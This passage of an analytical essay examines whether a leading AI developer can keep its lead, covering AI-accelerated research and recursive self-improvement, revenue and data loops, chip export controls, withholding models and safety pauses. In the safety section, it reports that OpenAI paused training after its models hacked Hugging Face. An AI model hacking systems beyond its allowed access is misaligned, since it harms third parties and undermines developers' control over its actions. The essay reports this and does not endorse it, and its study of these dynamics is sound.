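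The analyst Benedict Evans was already calling models commodities in May 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that their developers have no lasting protection from competition "except access to capital". That exception means scale could still secure a lasting lead, because if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, they may avoid a price war. But they need enough revenue, or patient enough investors, to pay for the next model before the premium on the current one runs out.

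## Looking for feedback that makes a lead grow

So far, the evidence suggests that B usually stays within a year of A and that A has little time to earn back its costs. That could change if being ahead helped A move faster. A's models could speed up its research, its revenue could pay for more compute, and its users could supply training data that B lacks. Shortages or export controls could also keep chips away from B. But B has models, customers and users too, so these widen A's lead only if A gains more from them than B does.

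### Models that speed up research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the most extreme possibility, a runaway loop in which AI systems that can do all of AI research quickly develop better systems, which then develop still better ones. Nobody has automated all of AI research, but models do a growing share of it.

Anthropic tracks that share with an index based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, but none of the work reached AL5.

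These shares don't show how much Claude speeds up the research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

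METR, the organisation behind the time horizons, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

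Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

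Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said its models had not reached this threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A document dated one day earlier says that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic calls this assessment uncertain. Anthropic therefore expects a sustained doubling but doesn't claim that its released models have caused one.

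### Whether the loop sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop must be to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Better models make research more productive, more research produces more efficient methods, and more efficient methods produce better models. The strength of the loop is the product of these three effects:

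strength = effect of ability on research × effect of research on efficiency × effect of efficiency on ability

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in the quantity before it. Progress keeps speeding up if the product of these effects is above 1, but below 1 it slows down unless the developer adds people or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents became available. If the ECI rises by 15 points in a year, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by 3.6, while a 15 percent gain would multiply it by eight. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The 9 percent estimate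 is uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

A strong feedback loop may also last only for a while. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that stage no longer needed any compute, training would still take half as much as before. AI might also speed up progress on work that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, without making models much better at the other tasks that customers pay for.

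Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He cites OpenAI's internal research tasks, where its models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, while benchmarks suggest they could do so on tasks of several hours.

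This is good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone. It is less relevant to A's lead, because Anthropic seems to have sped up while its researchers stayed in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant. Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. That argument is weaker now that METR has seen scores for models Anthropic had not released.

The two sides also disagree about whether research will keep getting harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, in which models went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem within a few years. The comparison is imperfect because a program can check a proof with little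 computing power, but testing a new training method may take thousands of chips.

### What a private gain does to A's lead

A loop does not have to sustain itself to help A. It can be enough that A's methods improve faster than B's and B doesn't learn how. Suppose A starts with ten times B's effective compute, and growing budgets, cheaper chips and shared methods multiply both companies' effective compute by 14 every year. A also finds private improvements that make its training g times as efficient each year. After t years,

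A's effective compute ÷ B's = 10 × g^t

months until B reaches A's present level = 12 × ln(10 × g^t) / ln(14)

The table shows A's lead after three years, using the Chinchilla exponent and the earlier estimate of 13 ECI points per tenfold increase.

| A's private gain per year | A's effective compute relative to B's | Lag in months | Lead in ECI points | Lead in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 10.5 | 13 | 0.013 |
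| 1.5 times | 34 times | 16 | 20 | 0.018 |
| 3 times | 270 times | 25 | 32 | 0.024 |
| 11 times | 13,000 times | 43 | 54 | 0.032 |

In the last row, A progresses 1.9 times as fast as B, which is what would happen if METR's estimate applied to A while B's pace stayed the same. A would then be more than three and a half years ahead, a dominant lead for almost any purpose. Its lead in loss would still be smaller than today's 0.043, because by then B would have only 0.042 of reducible loss left.

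This result depends on B never learning A's methods. If B learns each method six months after A does, A's advantage stops growing after half a year. With a private gain of 11 times a year, A's effective compute then settles at about 33 times B's, a gap of about 20 ECI points. B's lag is about 8 months, shorter than with no private gain, because B's effective compute now also grows 154-fold a year.

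B can also use its own models to speed up its research. If this speed-up begins once a model reaches a certain level of ability, B reaches that level 10.5 months after A and then follows the same path. The lag stays at 10.5 months, but A's lead in ECI points grows from 13 to about 25 because each month now brings nearly twice as much progress.

Anthropic is trying to keep its methods private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), gave the same reason and added that the information was commercially sensitive.

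But Anthropic also sells some of the tools that speed up its research. Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. Rivals that buy Anthropic's tools therefore get part of the same speed-up.

METR examined only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show whether Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals. OpenAI took back first place on the ECI in September 2026, almost a year after Anthropic's acceleration began. Either OpenAI had also sped up, or much of Anthropic's advantage was in unreleased models.

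### Revenue that pays for more compute

A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this already happens within individual companies. Anthropic, for example, has been buying more compute as its revenue has grown.

The loop makes a lead grow only if a small lead in ability brings a large advantage in sales. If ten times the compute adds 13 ECI points, twice the compute adds about 4 points, or three months of progress. If company A earned twice as much as company B and both spent the same share of revenue on compute, A would be about three months ahead. To be six months ahead, A would need four times B's revenue. Sales have not followed general ability nearly that closely, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues show.

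The feedback loop looks strongest in coding. Second Thoughts describes coding agents as both an enormous source of revenue and the tool that is accelerating AI research, so a company that leads in coding could both earn more and speed up its own research.

But early success also gives a company more ways to waste money, as OpenAI did when it divided its effort among too many products. Price competition would weaken the loop too, because A would have less left to spend on chips. B may also be able to pay for compute without AI revenue, as Google and Meta can with advertising profits. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues assumes that a growing company can buy more chips without driving up their price. That is doubtful for a buyer as large as Anthropic, which has already had to buy expensive short-term capacity.

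### Data from users

People who use a coding agent accept some of its changes, correct others and undo the rest. The agent's developer can turn records of these choices into training examples or new tasks for reinforcement learning. If the resulting model attracts more users, they produce more data.

Having ten times as many users makes this data less than ten times as useful. Suppose A handles a billion conversations a month and B handles 100 million. If a fault appears once in 10 million conversations, A sees it about 100 times a month and B about 10, so both have a good chance of finding it. If it appears once in a billion, A sees it about once a month and B about once in ten months. A's advantage is therefore mainly in rare problems, each of which affects few customers. It would be larger in specialised fields where B has hardly any users.

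There is little public evidence that this loop has kept anyone ahead. Google has enormous amounts of data and reaches people through Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs. Yet in an informal survey cited by Second Thoughts, fewer than 1 percent of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. Anthropic moved ahead in coding even though ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Records of the right kind of work probably matter more than the number of users.

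Contracts can break the loop, because many businesses don't allow developers to train on their data. B can also pay experts for examples or build tasks that a program can check, although this is harder in fields where good work depends on knowing what a particular customer wants.

### Scarce chips and export controls

When chips are scarce, A can reserve most of the supply and leave B waiting. This works only as long as supply grows slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If B merely kept its share, it would have ten times as much in 23 months. Companies with spare chips also rent them to rivals, as SpaceX does to Anthropic.

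A government can keep chips from foreign followers more effectively by banning sales to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for such a ban in a January 2025 essay, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. If China did not get them too, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in whether this happened.

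Amodei did not think DeepSeek's success showed that the controls were useless. He thought the company's costs were roughly in line with the general fall in training costs, and that cheaper training leads developers to build better models instead of spending less. He wrote that some of DeepSeek's chips had probably been smuggled, but that millions would be much harder to hide.

The controls could become less effective over time, because a chip shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to find more efficient methods and Chinese manufacturers a reason to make better chips. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or learn from the outputs of American models. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls, although this doesn't make his argument wrong.

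The gap in training compute seems to have widened as he expected. By the earlier estimates, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and GPT-6 Astra about 50 times as much as Kimi K3, though the Astra figure covers all training and the K3 figure only pretraining. A shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies and OpenAI each use about 90% of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

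The lag has not grown to match. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were at most about five months behind when they came out. Amodei himself wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese developers might have caught up by now without the controls, so the controls may well be working. But nearly two years after his essay, they have not produced a clearly growing lead.

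If the American accusation that Moonshot used Nvidia chips improperly is true, poor enforcement explains some of the missing effect. If AI starts to speed up AI research, compute could matter more than it has so far, because developers would need chips to run automated researchers as well as to train models.

### Withholding the strongest models

A developer can also extend its lead by keeping its best model private. Competitors then can't train on the model's answers, while the developer's own researchers can use it to build the next one. Outsiders will also underestimate the developer's lead.

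METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from public models alone that progress had not accelerated, apart from a single jump when Mythos arrived. With the unreleased models included, that argument no longer holds. The size of Anthropic's lead is still unclear, because OpenAI and Google may have unreleased models too.

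If A withholds a model, it loses the revenue and user data the model would have brought in, and it may lose its chance to be first on the market. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's staff had a comparable model all that time, so the loss was mostly commercial. To protect its technical lead, A may have to give up part of the market lead that funds it.

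### Slowing down for safety

Pausing development uses up a lead more directly, because rivals can keep working. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making sure a model behaves as intended). In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

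At 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.7 points, or up to half of a three-month lead. The actual loss is probably smaller because Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so it could keep doing research and improving existing models. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that the company kept releasing products.

Better security could make the delay worthwhile even for a company that cares only about its lead, because a rival that steals a model's parameters catches up at once. If theft would wipe out a 12-month lead over Chinese developers, a six-week delay is worthwhile once it lowers the probability of theft by about 12 percentage points. For a six-month lead, it would have to lower the probability by about 23 points.

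Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches. This briefly interrupts the research loop, though the company can keep using its older models. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers in the United States to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would keep U.S. developers from gaining on each other by skipping the wait, but developers in China could still use the time to catch up.

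How much a lead can improve safety depends on how long a slowdown has to be. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a sufficient slowdown would probably require an international agreement.
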